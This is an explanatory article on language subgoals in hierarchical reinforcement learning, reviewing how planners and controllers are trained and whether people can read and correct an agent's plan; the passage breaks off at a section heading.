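# Natural-language subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning: reading and overriding an agent's plan

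## What is a language subgoal, and what should it let people do?

A language subgoal is a sentence that names an artificial agent's next sub-task. It is used in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a family of methods that split an agent into a level that plans and a level that acts. The planning level produces the sentence, and the acting level turns it into actions. Researchers have built agents that use language subgoals for simple games and grid worlds since about 2019, and more recently for robots and cars. The two levels can also exchange numbers, and often do, but a sentence has the advantage that people can read it and replace it with a different one.

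*Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, in which an agent in a grid of four rooms has to reach a green exit behind a locked door. In one layout the task has four stages: the agent gets through a yellow door, fetches a red key, unlocks a red door with it and walks to the exit. At each stage it outputs a matching sentence, such as "open the yellow door", and then moves. The positions and door colours change from episode to episode, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. The sentences come from a small fixed grammar, so they are much more limited than free English.

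### One agent, two levels

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. The *state* s is the situation it is in, here an image of the grid with its keys and doors. An *action* a is one primitive move, such as a turn or a step forward; the grid agent has seven. After each action the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define as the discounted sum of future rewards:

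G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37% of its value.

A flat agent has one policy, which maps states to actions. The two-level agent has a planner, π(g|s), which picks a subgoal g given the state, and a controller, π(a|s,g), which picks actions given the state and the subgoal. In the grid, the controller acts for ten steps, then the planner picks again, whether or not the door is open. The planner can therefore pick the same sentence as the subgoal several times in a row.

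Using two levels makes it easier to find rewards that are rare. Suppose the only reward is at the exit (a *sparse* reward) and the shortest route takes 40 steps. An untrained flat agent moves at random and learns nothing until it happens to reach the exit. Seven actions allow 7⁴⁰ sequences of that length, roughly 10³⁴, and hardly any of them reach the exit. A planner that chooses one of ten sentences at each of four stages has only 10,000 possible plans, provided the controller can already execute each sentence. Klissarov and colleagues add that having fewer decisions between start and reward makes it easier to work out which of them mattered, and that a skill such as opening doors can serve in many tasks. The drawback is less flexibility. In their example, a stuck door needs a push and a jiggle, which a ready-made door-opening skill may not include.

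On the four-room task, Prakash and colleagues' flat agent finished 30% of episodes under sparse reward, and their two-level agent finished 95%. This comparison overstates the hierarchy's advantage, because the two-level agent's planner learned from 1,000 demonstrations and its controller was rewarded for every completed sub-task. With more frequent rewards, the flat agent finished 70%. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Two flat methods reached 37.5% and 59.1% success, and an existing two-level method called HiPER reached 83.3%.

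Hierarchy often helps, but not necessarily for the reasons people give. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested the supposed benefits separately on movement, navigation and manipulation tasks, and found that most of the gain came from better exploration. Simpler exploration methods without a hierarchy did about as well. If that is right, a better score is a weak argument for putting subgoals into words, because subgoals in other formats can improve exploration too.

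### Four formats for a subgoal

The most direct format is a target state. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a simulated four-legged robot. Every few steps, the planner outputs a desired change g in the positions of the body and joints. The controller's reward is −‖s + g − s′‖, the negative of the distance between the target s + g and the state s′ it reached. This gives the controller a useful signal at every step, even when it doesn't reach the target. In the grid, the equivalent of "open the yellow door" would be a set of coordinates next to the door plus a flag for "open".

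Whether people can read a target state depends on the task. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) drew the target as a green dot. For a robot arm moving a block across a table, the dot sat roughly halfway between the block and its destination, and the plan was obvious. For a robot hand turning a cube between its fingers, the target was an orientation, and the researchers found it harder to see that the subgoal lay on the way to the goal. They based both judgments on their own viewing of still frames and did not test other people.

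A learned vector is harder still to read. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), the planner outputs a direction in an internal space that it has learned, and the controller earns extra reward for moving that way. The researchers deliberately designed the training to give the goals meaning, arguing that training the whole network on the final reward alone would have made them "just internal latent variables of the model". To interpret the goals in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they searched for the later game state that best matched each direction, and many of the matches were sensible waypoints. A person can decode such a subgoal afterwards with some effort, but would find it harder to write a new one by hand.

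The third format is a symbolic label, which looks readable but needs some care to interpret. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) annotates each task with a *policy sketch*, a short sequence of named sub-tasks. In the paper's crafting game, the sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the sketch for making a stick is "get wood, use workbench". Each label has its own small policy, which runs until it outputs a stop action and control passes to the next label. The learner has no information about what a label means and gets a reward only for the finished object. But the policy for "get wood" learns to get wood because the label appears in several sketches, and getting wood is the behaviour that leads to reward in all of them.

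On tasks of four or five stages, a randomly acting agent essentially never found the reward. The agent with sketches completed 89% of the crafting tasks, while the best alternative completed 49%. When given sketches for two tasks it had never trained on, it completed 77%. The subgoals have English names for the researchers' benefit, and the agent would learn exactly the same thing if "get wood" were renamed "b7" throughout.

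Unlike a label, a sentence has parts that carry information. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made sentences the interface between planner and controller for an agent that pushes objects around a table. They define success with a function Ψ(s,g), which equals 1 if state s satisfies sentence g and 0 otherwise. "Red ball in front of blue cube" is true of endlessly many arrangements, so reaching any of them counts as success.

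Sentences can also combine known words in new ways. Jiang and colleagues trained the controller on instructions that never had "red" in their first half, then tested it on instructions that all did. It completed about 8 instructions per episode, compared with 20 on the training set. A controller using a code with the same information but no word structure completed 0.8, hardly better than random. This shows that word structure can help a controller generalise to unseen combinations, but the sentences were program-generated and described coloured objects, so the result is little evidence about open-ended English.

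A subgoal written as a sentence is general but leaves out detail. *Dream What I Can* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block into position. The instruction "Push the T shape from left to right" doesn't specify where to touch the block or which intermediate positions to aim for. The paper's planner instead generates a series of images of target states, and it produced more successful plans than a language-based planner on three block-arranging tasks. The two planners also differ in other ways, so the format may not account for all of the difference. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the choice of format as a trade-off in which geometric targets allow checks before execution, learned features make joint training easier but are hard to interpret, and language allows correction.

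### What reading and overriding require

People who build agents with language subgoals promise that an observer can read the agent's plan and that a person can override it. Jiang and colleagues expect readable instructions to make failures easier to recognise and diagnose. To override the plan, a person could replace one sentence or take over from the planner altogether, as an expert did in Prakash and colleagues' grid.

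Take reading first. Someone sees "open the red door" on a screen and expects the agent to open the red door. That expectation is only worth something if the words mean what they normally mean and the controller then does what they describe. To override, the person has to spot that the sentence is wrong, think of a better one and enter it before the damage is done, and the new sentence has to change what the agent does. That makes four conditions:

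1. The words keep their ordinary meaning.
2. The controller carries them out. This is *text-action alignment*.
3. The action depends on them: changing the sentence, with all else fixed, changes the action accordingly. This is *causal dependence*.
4. A person can notice a bad subgoal and supply a better one in time.

The grid agent can break any one of these while the other three hold.

Further training can change what words mean to the agent, which is called *semantic drift*. For example, the agent might swap "red" and "yellow", so that when the planner outputs "open the red door", the controller opens the yellow one. The controller still follows the planner's sentence, and a different sentence would still send it elsewhere. The agent also reaches the exit as often as before, so a reward for reaching the exit does nothing to discourage the swap. But the swap can make a sensible correction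 harmful. An observer who reads the plan and knows that the red door is locked might type "open the yellow door". The agent would have opened the yellow door anyway, but the correction sends it to the red one.

Execution can fail even when the vocabulary is intact. Suppose the planner correctly outputs "pick up the red key", but the controller gets stuck in a corner on the way to the key and uses up its ten steps. An observer sees the problem at once. The text still affects what the controller does, since another sentence would send it in another direction, but no sentence will make it pick up the key. The overall score may not reveal this kind of failure. In one of Beyret and colleagues' episodes, the robot hand ran out of time before reaching its subgoal but still turned the cube to the final orientation. Finding such failures requires checking each subgoal, which is why the *Physical AI*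 survey by Gao and colleagues recommends measuring success separately at each level.

Dependence is the easiest condition to overlook, because an agent can lack it and still achieve every subgoal it displays. The planner chooses the subgoal g from the state s, and the controller also receives s. If the yellow door always comes first, the controller can learn to open it whenever it is closed and in view, without using the sentence. If an observer then decides that the agent should fetch the key first and types "pick up the red key", the agent opens the yellow door anyway. The displayed subgoal described the action but had no effect on it. Alignment is therefore not enough for *faithfulness*, which requires the text to reflect the process that produced the action.

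Designers can do something about this. Prakash and colleagues trained their controller on randomly chosen subgoals, so that it could not tell from the image alone which sub-task would earn the reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues built their network so that the planner's vector always has some influence on the choice of action. That influence alone does not meet the condition, which requires a new subgoal to change the action in the way the subgoal describes.

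At ten moves a second, the grid agent's ten-step subgoals would give a person one second to read each sentence, judge it and type a replacement. Some agents switch subgoals after even fewer actions. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found that by the end of training, HiPER was replacing a subgoal only one turn old on more than half of all turns. When they added penalties for switching subgoals too early and for keeping them too long, subgoals lasted about four turns on average in the household tasks, and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. No people were reading the subgoals in that experiment, but making them last longer did not reduce performance there.

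More time only helps if the mistake is visible in the sentence. The subgoal "Pick up the red key" is the same whether the agent is about to walk around an obstacle or into it.

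## How are the planner and the controller trained?

To an untrained controller, "open the yellow door" and "pick up the red key" are different inputs with no connection to doors or keys. Training has to link each sentence to the behaviour a person would expect from it. The planner then has to learn when to output each sentence, preferably without breaking that link.

Jiang and colleagues used a program to check whether a sentence is true of a scene. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) instead recorded people giving and following instructions, and trained the planner and the controller to imitate them. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) also started from recordings, but then improved the planner with reinforcement learning while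 keeping the controller fixed.

### A program that checks the sentences

The simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' simulated table holds five coloured balls. The agent chooses a ball and pushes it in one of eight directions, which gives 40 possible actions. The simulator records which balls are to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind each other. A ball counts as to the right of another if it lies within a maximum distance of that ball and within a maximum angle of that direction. Each sentence comes with a small program, the function Ψ(s,g), which checks this record and returns 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A programmer therefore chose what the words mean, and the controller gets no reward for interpreting them differently.

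The controller gets its reward only when an action makes the sentence newly true. If s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it, then

R = 1 if Ψ(s,g) = 0 and Ψ(s′,g) = 1, and R = 0 otherwise.

Without the condition on s, the controller could collect reward for leaving alone a scene that already satisfied the sentence.

This reward is hard to learn from. An agent that pushes balls at random completes about 0.2 instructions in an episode of 100 steps, and it gets no reward for a near miss. The four-legged robot of Nachum, Lee and colleagues could get partial credit for moving closer to its target position, but there is no obvious way to measure how far an arrangement of balls is from satisfying a sentence.

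Jiang and colleagues' solution is *hindsight instruction relabelling*. It builds on an older method, hindsight experience replay, in which a robot that misses its target position trains on the attempt as if the position it did reach had been the target. Relabelling does the same with sentences. Suppose the instruction is to get the cyan ball to the right of the red ball. The controller pushes the cyan ball and misses, but the ball comes to rest behind the green one. The agent stores the push in its memory twice, with a different instruction each time:

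| Instruction in the record | True before the push? | True after it? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan ball to the right of the red ball | No | No | 0 |
| Cyan ball behind the green ball | No | Yes | 1 |

The push didn't carry out the original instruction, but it did carry out the other instruction, which nobody had given. The simulator finds such instructions by listing everything that was false before the push and true after it. Ψ has to confirm the new instruction too, so the standard for success stays the same.

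The pushes before this one can also get some credit. For each step, the agent picks four later moments at which some sentence became true and stores the step with those sentences and a discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a push made three steps before the cyan ball reached its place behind the green one would get 0.9³, or about 0.73. The method does not check whether the earlier push helped. Jiang and colleagues admit that these rewards are not the true discounted values, but found them good enough to learn from.

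This works because the controller learns by Q-learning. A network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, given the state and the instruction, and the controller usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network can learn from any stored step, whichever instruction the agent was following at the time.

The trained controller completed 21.5 instructions per episode, and it did equally well on instructions that the researchers had randomly held out of training. They drew each instruction at random from those that the scene did not yet satisfy, so a controller could rarely have inferred the instruction from the scene alone. The result is good evidence that the controller's actions depend on the sentence and usually achieve what it describes. It does not measure how well a planner chooses sentences.

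### Does the controller need words?

To test whether the controller benefits from the sentences being made of words, Jiang and colleagues gave it the same instructions in other forms. One was the code with which it had done hardly better than random on new uses of "red". A separate network made this code by compressing each sentence into a vector from which it could recover every word. With these vectors, the controller completed only 6.3 instructions per episode, even when tested on those it had trained on. A conference reviewer reasonably asked why a code that preserves the whole sentence should count as having no word structure, and Jiang and colleagues concede in the published paper that it may still have some.

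The reviewer also suggested a bag-of-words version, which keeps the words but drops their order. In the published results, it learns faster at first, then levels off at around 8 instructions per episode. It could hardly do much better, because it can't distinguish "red ball to the right of blue ball" from "blue ball to the right of red ball", which contain the same words.

Another version identified each instruction by an arbitrary number instead of a sentence. With 600 numbers for 600 instructions, it did at least as well as the controller that read sentences. When the researchers gave each instruction up to 20 different numbers, for 12,000 in total, its performance fell sharply. The controller that read sentences coped with more than 10,000 paraphrases and learned faster as paraphrases were added. Words therefore don't improve the controller's score over numbers when the list of commands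 is short, but they do when there are many ways to say related things.

### How the planner picks a sentence

The planner starts training once the controller has finished. It also uses Q-learning, but its actions are sentences from a fixed list, which has 80 sentences for the five-ball table and 240 for tables that also hold cubes and cylinders. The planner estimates the value of every sentence on the list and outputs the one with the highest estimate. The controller acts on that sentence for five steps, and then the planner chooses again. In one task, the planner has to make ten statements about the balls' positions true at the same time. It receives a reward of −10 at every step until all ten hold, so it earns no more for getting nine right than for getting none.

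All three reviewers saw it as a weakness that the planner's network treats each sentence as a separate option. To the network, "red ball in front of blue ball" is no more closely related to "red ball behind blue ball" than to anything else on the list. Only the controller takes the words as input, so renaming the options would make no difference to what the planner learns, as with the labels in policy sketches. Jiang and colleagues also tried a planner that generates sentences. On one sorting task it performed about as well as one that picks from a list, but its sentence generator tended to leave out some kinds of sentence altogether.

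The complete agent solved all three five-ball tasks almost every time. A flat Q-learning agent solved two of them. Two other hierarchical methods, HIRO and Option-Critic, solved none. HIRO is the target-state method of Nachum, Lee and colleagues, and Option-Critic tries to discover useful sub-behaviours from the final reward alone. When the agents worked from images, the flat agent failed on all three tasks, but the agent with sentences still solved them.

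These comparisons are less impressive than they look, because only the language agent received the checker's output at every step, showing which relations had just become true. One reviewer called the comparison unfair and thought most of the gain came from relabelling. The experiments on the controller alone are more convincing, because the versions with vectors and numbers learned from the same checker.

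Jiang and colleagues also tried their method in the crafting game of Andreas and colleagues, where it needed less experience than policy sketches. The agent again had extra information, this time a reward for completing each sub-task. It also had a separate network for each sub-task, so the wording of the subgoals had no effect.

### Relabelling without a hand-written checker

A simulator can provide the function Ψ because it tracks the position of every ball, but a real kitchen has no such function built in. Researchers have since looked for other ways to identify which instruction a failed attempt happened to satisfy. In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the agent's successes, where the instruction is known to match the outcome, and then used it to generate new instructions for the failures. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction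 Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a large language model instead, so nobody has to define the possible instructions in advance.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots that run on a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and text into movements. A person supplies the instruction, and there is no planner. In the paper's example, the robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts the tape in instead. A vision-language model then uses the video to relabel the attempt "put the tape in the bowl".

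The robot tries each instruction eight times. If at least seven attempts succeed, the method relabels nothing. Otherwise, the vision-language model uses a list of the objects in the scene to describe what the robot did in one of the failures as a new instruction, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot only moved its arm around. The model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear.

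On simulated tasks, this matched the final performance of a standard reinforcement learning method with about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard method. Xu and colleagues also shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts, so that they no longer described what the robot had done, and left everything else unchanged. Success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%. Extra reward alone therefore does not produce the gain, which depends on the instructions matching the behaviour.

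The robot now learns what a sentence means from the vision-language model's judgment, so if that model consistently mistakes a nudge for a grasp, the robot will learn that "pick up" includes nudging. The method also needs the robot to fail in different ways. Before this training, the physical robot often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. "Pick up the tape" is a correct label for such an attempt, but a robot that only ever grabbed the tape could match that label every time without using the text.

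### Imitating pairs of people

Hu and colleagues had no checker, and one would have been difficult to write for their setting. They built a version of MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which each side mines minerals, constructs buildings and trains an army. Each of the seven unit types is strong against some types and weak against others. For example, archers can shoot down dragons, which most other units can't harm. Players can't see areas of the map far from their units, so sending out scouts is useful.

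The researchers had people play in pairs against simple programmed opponents. One person, the instructor, typed commands in free English but could not control the units. The other, the executor, controlled the units and was told to carry out the commands rather than try to win. The instructor could pause the game to think and could warn an executor who strayed from the instructions. New players first took the executor's role in practice games, where scripts checked whether they carried out commands such as "build a barrack". The researchers excluded anyone who had not passed after five games.

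The result was 5,392 games with 76,045 instructions, 50,669 of them unique. A typical game lasted 16 minutes and had 14 instructions, each taking about seven actions to carry out. The most frequent instruction was simply "Attack". Others included "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", "If attacked retreat south" and "Fight u peaas".

Both levels learn by *behaviour cloning*, which means that training makes them assign a high probability to whatever the person did in the recording. For the controller, Hu and colleagues minimise

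L = −log P(c|s) − (1 − c) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ|s).

Here s contains the state of the game and the recent instructions, c is 1 if all units carried on with what they were doing, and aᵢ is the action the person chose for unit i. If the person gave no new orders, only the first term counts. The planner's loss has the same form, but its c is 1 if the instructor left the current command in place, and its second term is the negative log-probability of the instructor's new sentence.

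For each unit, the controller considers the last five instructions, because an order to scout may still apply to one peasant after the instructor has told the others to mine. It then picks one of seven types of action, such as moving or attacking, and finally a target. The planner decides whether a new instruction is due and, if so, selects one from the 50, 250 or 500 most common instructions in the recordings. The people in the recordings could word their instructions freely, but the planner "can't formulate original sentences", according to Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game* (2019).

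Hu and colleagues tested the agents against one that imitates people's actions without seeing any instructions. The planner was the same throughout, with 500 sentences, and only the way the controller read them varied:

| How the controller reads instructions | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| A separate code for each sentence | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
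| Words without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The top row shows the agent without language playing against a copy of itself. The best language agent won nearly twice as many games as it lost. When its controller received only the current instruction instead of the last five, the agent won 52.9% of its games.

A longer list of sentences also helped, if the planner could make use of it. With a planner that encodes sentences word by word, wins rose from 47.8% with 50 sentences to 55.4% with 250 and 57.9% with 500. With a planner that has a separate code for each sentence, wins rose from 44.6% to 49.7%, then fell to 43.1%. This matches the result on Jiang and colleagues' table, where arbitrary codes worked for small sets and fell behind on large ones. The agent whose planner ignored word order and had only 50 sentences roughly tied with the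 agent without language, winning 41.3% of its games and losing 41.2%, although Hu and colleagues write that every agent with language beat the one without.

A higher win rate doesn't mean that the controller always follows its instructions. Cloning trains it to predict a person's next move, which it can often do from the game state alone. For example, an idle peasant next to a mineral patch is probably about to mine. The controller's average loss on the recorded actions was 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them. If the losses use natural logarithms, the instructions gave a real but modest improvement, making the person's actual moves about 1.3 times as probable on a typical example.

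Hu and colleagues watched the agents play and found most instructions and actions plausible. The controller could often count correctly in commands like "build 3 dragons", but it sometimes acted with no instruction at all. The researchers attribute this partly to people having done the same, and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. The planner sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have. They don't report how often either problem occurred.

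These failures weaken Facebook AI's suggestion that understanding an action "could be as simple as reading its internal transcript". If the controller acts without an instruction, the transcript doesn't explain the action. If the planner orders an attack by dragons that don't exist, the transcript is clear but doesn't help predict what will happen next.

### Freezing the controller

Imitation alone also limits how good the planner can become. Hu and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, but if both the planner and the controller are trained on reward, the language they use can drift from ordinary English. Ahuja and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training only the planner.

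Their agent moves through a simulated 3D world, where it has to reach a golden apple behind a gate. The gate opens when the agent places an object of the right colour, the "key", on a sensor. In the two easy tasks there is only one key, right in front of the agent at the start. In the two hard tasks there are many objects, and the agent can't see the sensor's colour from where it starts. It has to look around before it picks up an object, because the keys are on a different level from the sensors and it can't try them all. In the hardest task there are two gates with an apple behind each, and the available keys can open only one of the gates.

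The recordings again come from pairs of people. A "Setter" watches and types instructions into a chat window, and a "Solver" moves the figure. The controller receives the Setter's instructions and the figure's first-person view, and it learns by cloning the Solver's movements across a large range of tasks. Ahuja and colleagues then freeze its weights.

The planner trains with two losses at once:

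L = w_BC · L_BC + w_RL · L_RL.

The cloning loss L_BC is the sum of −ln π(g|o) over the Setter's sentences g, where o is what the agent has observed so far. It falls as the planner becomes more likely to output what a person typed. For the reinforcement learning loss, the planner produces its own sentences and the frozen controller acts on them. In standard form, this loss sums −(R − V) ln π(g|o) over the planner's sentences, where R is the return that followed and V is the return the planner predicted. Suppose V is 0.3 and the agent gets the apple, for a return of 1. Then R − V is +0.7, and training makes the sentences that led to the apple more likely. If the agent fails and gets 0, R − V is −0.3, and training makes the sentences it followed less likely.

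The planner outputs a new sentence every eight steps. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' planner and the one in MiniRTS, it composes each sentence instead of choosing one from a list. For the planner, the controller is part of the environment, like the gates and the sensors.

A planner trained with only one of the two losses did not learn any of the four tasks in the time available. When Ahuja and colleagues used both losses but weighted one 1,000 times more heavily than in the balanced setting, the agent did reasonably well on the easy tasks and failed on the hard ones. Comparable weights worked best. A likely reason is that a planner without human examples has to search through an enormous number of word sequences, nearly all of them meaningless to the controller. A planner that only imitates gives instructions meant for a human Solver, who makes different mistakes from the controller.

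The researchers also trained a flat agent on the same recordings. It imitated the Solver's movements, learned from the apple reward and, as an extra task, predicted the Setter's sentences. It learned the easy tasks more slowly than the two-level agent and never learned the hard ones. Giving the sentence prediction more weight, or none, did not help. So an agent did better when a sentence directed its movements for a while than when it only saw the sentences in training.

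Ahuja and colleagues argue that freezing the controller while the planner trains makes the agent more interpretable, because the two levels can't develop a private code. They are right about the controller. In the four-room grid, a frozen controller could never learn to swap "red" and "yellow", even if the swap would increase reward. The same is true of Jiang and colleagues' agent, whose controller also stays fixed while the planner trains.

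But freezing the controller only keeps its response to each sentence from changing. That response may have been wrong to begin with, and the planner may not use the sentence for its ordinary purpose. Suppose the controller tends to veer left when given "move forward". The planner could learn to output "move forward" when the agent needs to go left, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets the agent to the apple. The cloning loss discourages this by keeping the planner close to what people typed, but it is only one term in the sum.

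The planner's commands give some idea of how it adapts. Ahuja and colleagues recorded 80 episodes, 20 for each task, and counted every instruction that appeared at least 100 times. Successful runs on the hard tasks needed many more instructions, and a wider variety of them, than runs on the easy ones. "Drop it", "Move back" and "Move forward" were notably more common in the hard tasks. The researchers suggest that the planner says "Drop it" to correct the controller when it has picked up the wrong object, and uses the movement commands to find out which key it needs.

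If so, the planner has learned something useful about its controller, and an observer could follow it in plain English. But the counts aren't enough to show this, because the hard tasks have many more objects to pick up by mistake, and the mistake could just as well be the planner's own. To find out, one would have to check what the planner asked for before each "Drop it" and whether the controller then let go.

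*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) trains the planner and the controller together, rather than freezing the controller, on a game that comes with written tips. Every few steps, the planner selects the tip that best suits the current state, and the controller acts on it. A frozen pretrained language model encodes the tips, and a small trainable network adapts these encodings to the game. The planner earns extra reward when the encoding of the selected tip resembles the average encoding of the states that follow.

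This is supposed to reward tips that match what the agent does. But the agent learns both encodings as it plays, so they can become similar even if the behaviour doesn't fit the tip as a person would understand it. Jiang and colleagues had Ψ as an outside check on this, but this design has no equivalent. Zhang and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of their design, and their agent does at least display one readable tip at a time.

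In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model acts as the planner, and the controller gradually takes over skills that used to need several subgoals. Once the controller has fully mastered a simple goal, the planner can assign it in a single decision. This is efficient, but it gives an observer fewer subgoals to read. In the four-room grid, the agent might display only "go to the exit" instead of four separate steps, and the observer could not intervene between the yellow door and the red key.

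All three groups behind the main recipes mention interpretability as an advantage of language, but none tested whether people could predict or correct an agent's behavior by reading its subgoals. The last column of the table lists the evidence they provide.

| | Source of the language | Planner's sentences | Controller | Evidence of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Program-generated sentences, with a program to check them | Listed (80 or 240) | Trained first, then left unchanged | Number of randomly drawn instructions completed; Jiang and colleagues' captioned videos |
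| Hu and colleagues | Commands typed by human instructors | Listed (up to 500 common human commands) | Trainable, by cloning only | The researchers' impressions of games, including failures, without counts |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Commands typed by human Setters | Free | Cloned, then frozen | One illustrated episode; command counts from 80 episodes |

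## What happens when an expert takes over the planning?

Prakash and colleagues tested the trained grid agent from 2021 once on its own and once with a human expert, who read each subgoal and replaced the wrong ones. This was a series of *corrections*, in which a person replaces one subgoal and then lets the agent continue, though Prakash and colleagues call it taking over the planning. In a full *takeover*, the person issues every subgoal. In both cases, the controller has to carry out the person's sentences as well as it carries out the planner's.

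### Correcting a planner in the grid world

When Prakash and colleagues trained the controller on random subgoals, they altered the grid so that the agent could complete any subgoal without completing the others first. This prepares the controller well for an expert's corrections, because it practises every command by itself and not just in the usual order.

The planner learned by behaviour cloning from a scripted bot, which solved the task and supplied the correct subgoal for each state. Every ten steps, the planner chooses a sentence using only the current image, so it has no record of any correction the expert has just made.

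The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and tested the agent in the four-room grid and in a six-room grid with more colours:

| Demonstrations | 4 rooms: completed unaided | 4 rooms: corrections per episode | 6 rooms: completed unaided | 6 rooms: corrections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 5.9 | 15% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 55% | 4.85 | 30% | 6.1 |
| 250 | not reported | not reported | 65% | 5.05 |
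| 500 | 90% | 1.05 | 75% | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.26 |

More demonstrations improved both measures. In the four-room grid, going from 50 to 1,000 demonstrations raised unaided completion from 30% to 95% and cut the expert's corrections from 5.9 to 0.5 per episode. With 50 demonstrations, the two-level agent did no better in either grid than the flat agent that learned from sparse reward.

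The expert steps in about ten times for every failure that could have been prevented, so the numbers don't fit well with the idea that an occasional correction turns a 95% agent into a 100% agent. The unaided agent fails in about five of every 100 episodes, while the expert steps in about 50 times per 100 supervised episodes. The other rows give similar ratios, between 8 and 11 in four rooms and between 9 and 15 in six.

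One possible reason is that the episodes that would have failed without the expert need many corrections. For example, the planner might output "go to the goal" while the last door is still locked, and the expert replaces this with "pick up the red key". Ten steps later, the agent is still heading for the key, so the planner receives nearly the same image and outputs "go to the goal" again. Something like this probably happened with the weakest planner, which needed an average of 5.9 corrections on the four-room task. That task has only four sub-tasks, which suggests that the expert had to correct some of them more than once.

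The expert may also have corrected mistakes that would have done no harm. An agent on its own can waste ten steps following a wrong sentence, then output the right one and still reach the exit. That episode counts as a success in the unaided test, but an expert who replaces every wrong sentence would have intervened.

Prakash and colleagues don't report which of these happened, and the answer affects how much work the expert has to do. In the first case, the agent rarely needs the expert but needs them badly when it does. In the second, the expert could have left most of the mistakes uncorrected, if there was a way to tell which ones. A count of corrections for each episode would probably show which happened. An average of 0.5 corrections per episode could mean that one episode in twenty needed ten, or that every second episode needed one.

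The sample is also small. Prakash and colleagues say that every figure is an average over 50 runs, but a 95% completion rate would then mean 47.5 successful runs. Five of the nine completion rates have this problem, and all nine are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 runs. The researchers may have rounded their figures, but if there were only 20 runs, the 95% rate means one run failed.

The most important missing number is the completion rate with the expert's help. That rate would show how good the controller is, because if the expert makes sure that every sentence is right, any remaining failures are the controller's. The researchers describe their count as the corrections required to complete the task, which only suggests that the supervised episodes succeeded. The paper also leaves out how many experts took part, how long they needed and how many wrong sentences they missed. Half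 a correction per episode understates the workload, since the expert has to read all the sentences to find the wrong one.

### Editing the plan before it runs

In *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) proposed showing the person a complete plan instead. The agent is a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks. A subgoal is a set of true-or-false statements about the scene, such as "the arm is holding the red block" or "the red and green blocks are close together".

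The planner is a classical search program. It has a list of possible actions, such as "pick up the red block", with the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting arrangement to the goal. The controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make the statements in a subgoal true. It works on each subgoal for a fixed number of steps and then moves on to the next.

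A plan for clearing four blocks off a desk has eight steps, two for each block, in which the robot arm picks it up and then puts it in a bin. A person can read the plan before the arm moves, add steps and change their order. The researchers also suggest that a person or a second robot could deal with the green block while the first robot deals with the red one. The planner could then quickly work out a new plan for the rest.

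The agent completed 90% to 100% of episodes on all eight tasks. A flat agent with the same kind of goals completed 80% on one task, where it tended to knock a block off the table, and at most 30% on the others. Nobody interrupted the planner or controller or edited a plan in these experiments, and the researchers leave studies with people for later. A person would have to write the edits as formal statements, because the agent has no language interface yet.

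The search program orders the steps correctly by its own rules, so a person's edits are useful mainly where the rules leave something out. For example, the plan might start with a block at the back of the desk, and a person might notice that the arm will knock over the blocks in front. Because the whole list is on the screen, they can take their time and fix this before anything moves. The 2021 agent's planner, however, produces only the next sentence, so an expert who approves "open the yellow door" can't tell that "go to the goal" will follow too early.

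But a plan can become wrong after the person has approved it. If the arm drops the red block during the second step, the controller still moves on to the third when the time for the second is up. Someone has to be watching, as in the grid, or the planner has to make a new plan, which won't necessarily include the person's edits. Replacing one command at a time takes more attention, but the person can respond to what has just happened.

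### Six kinds of command for a robot arm

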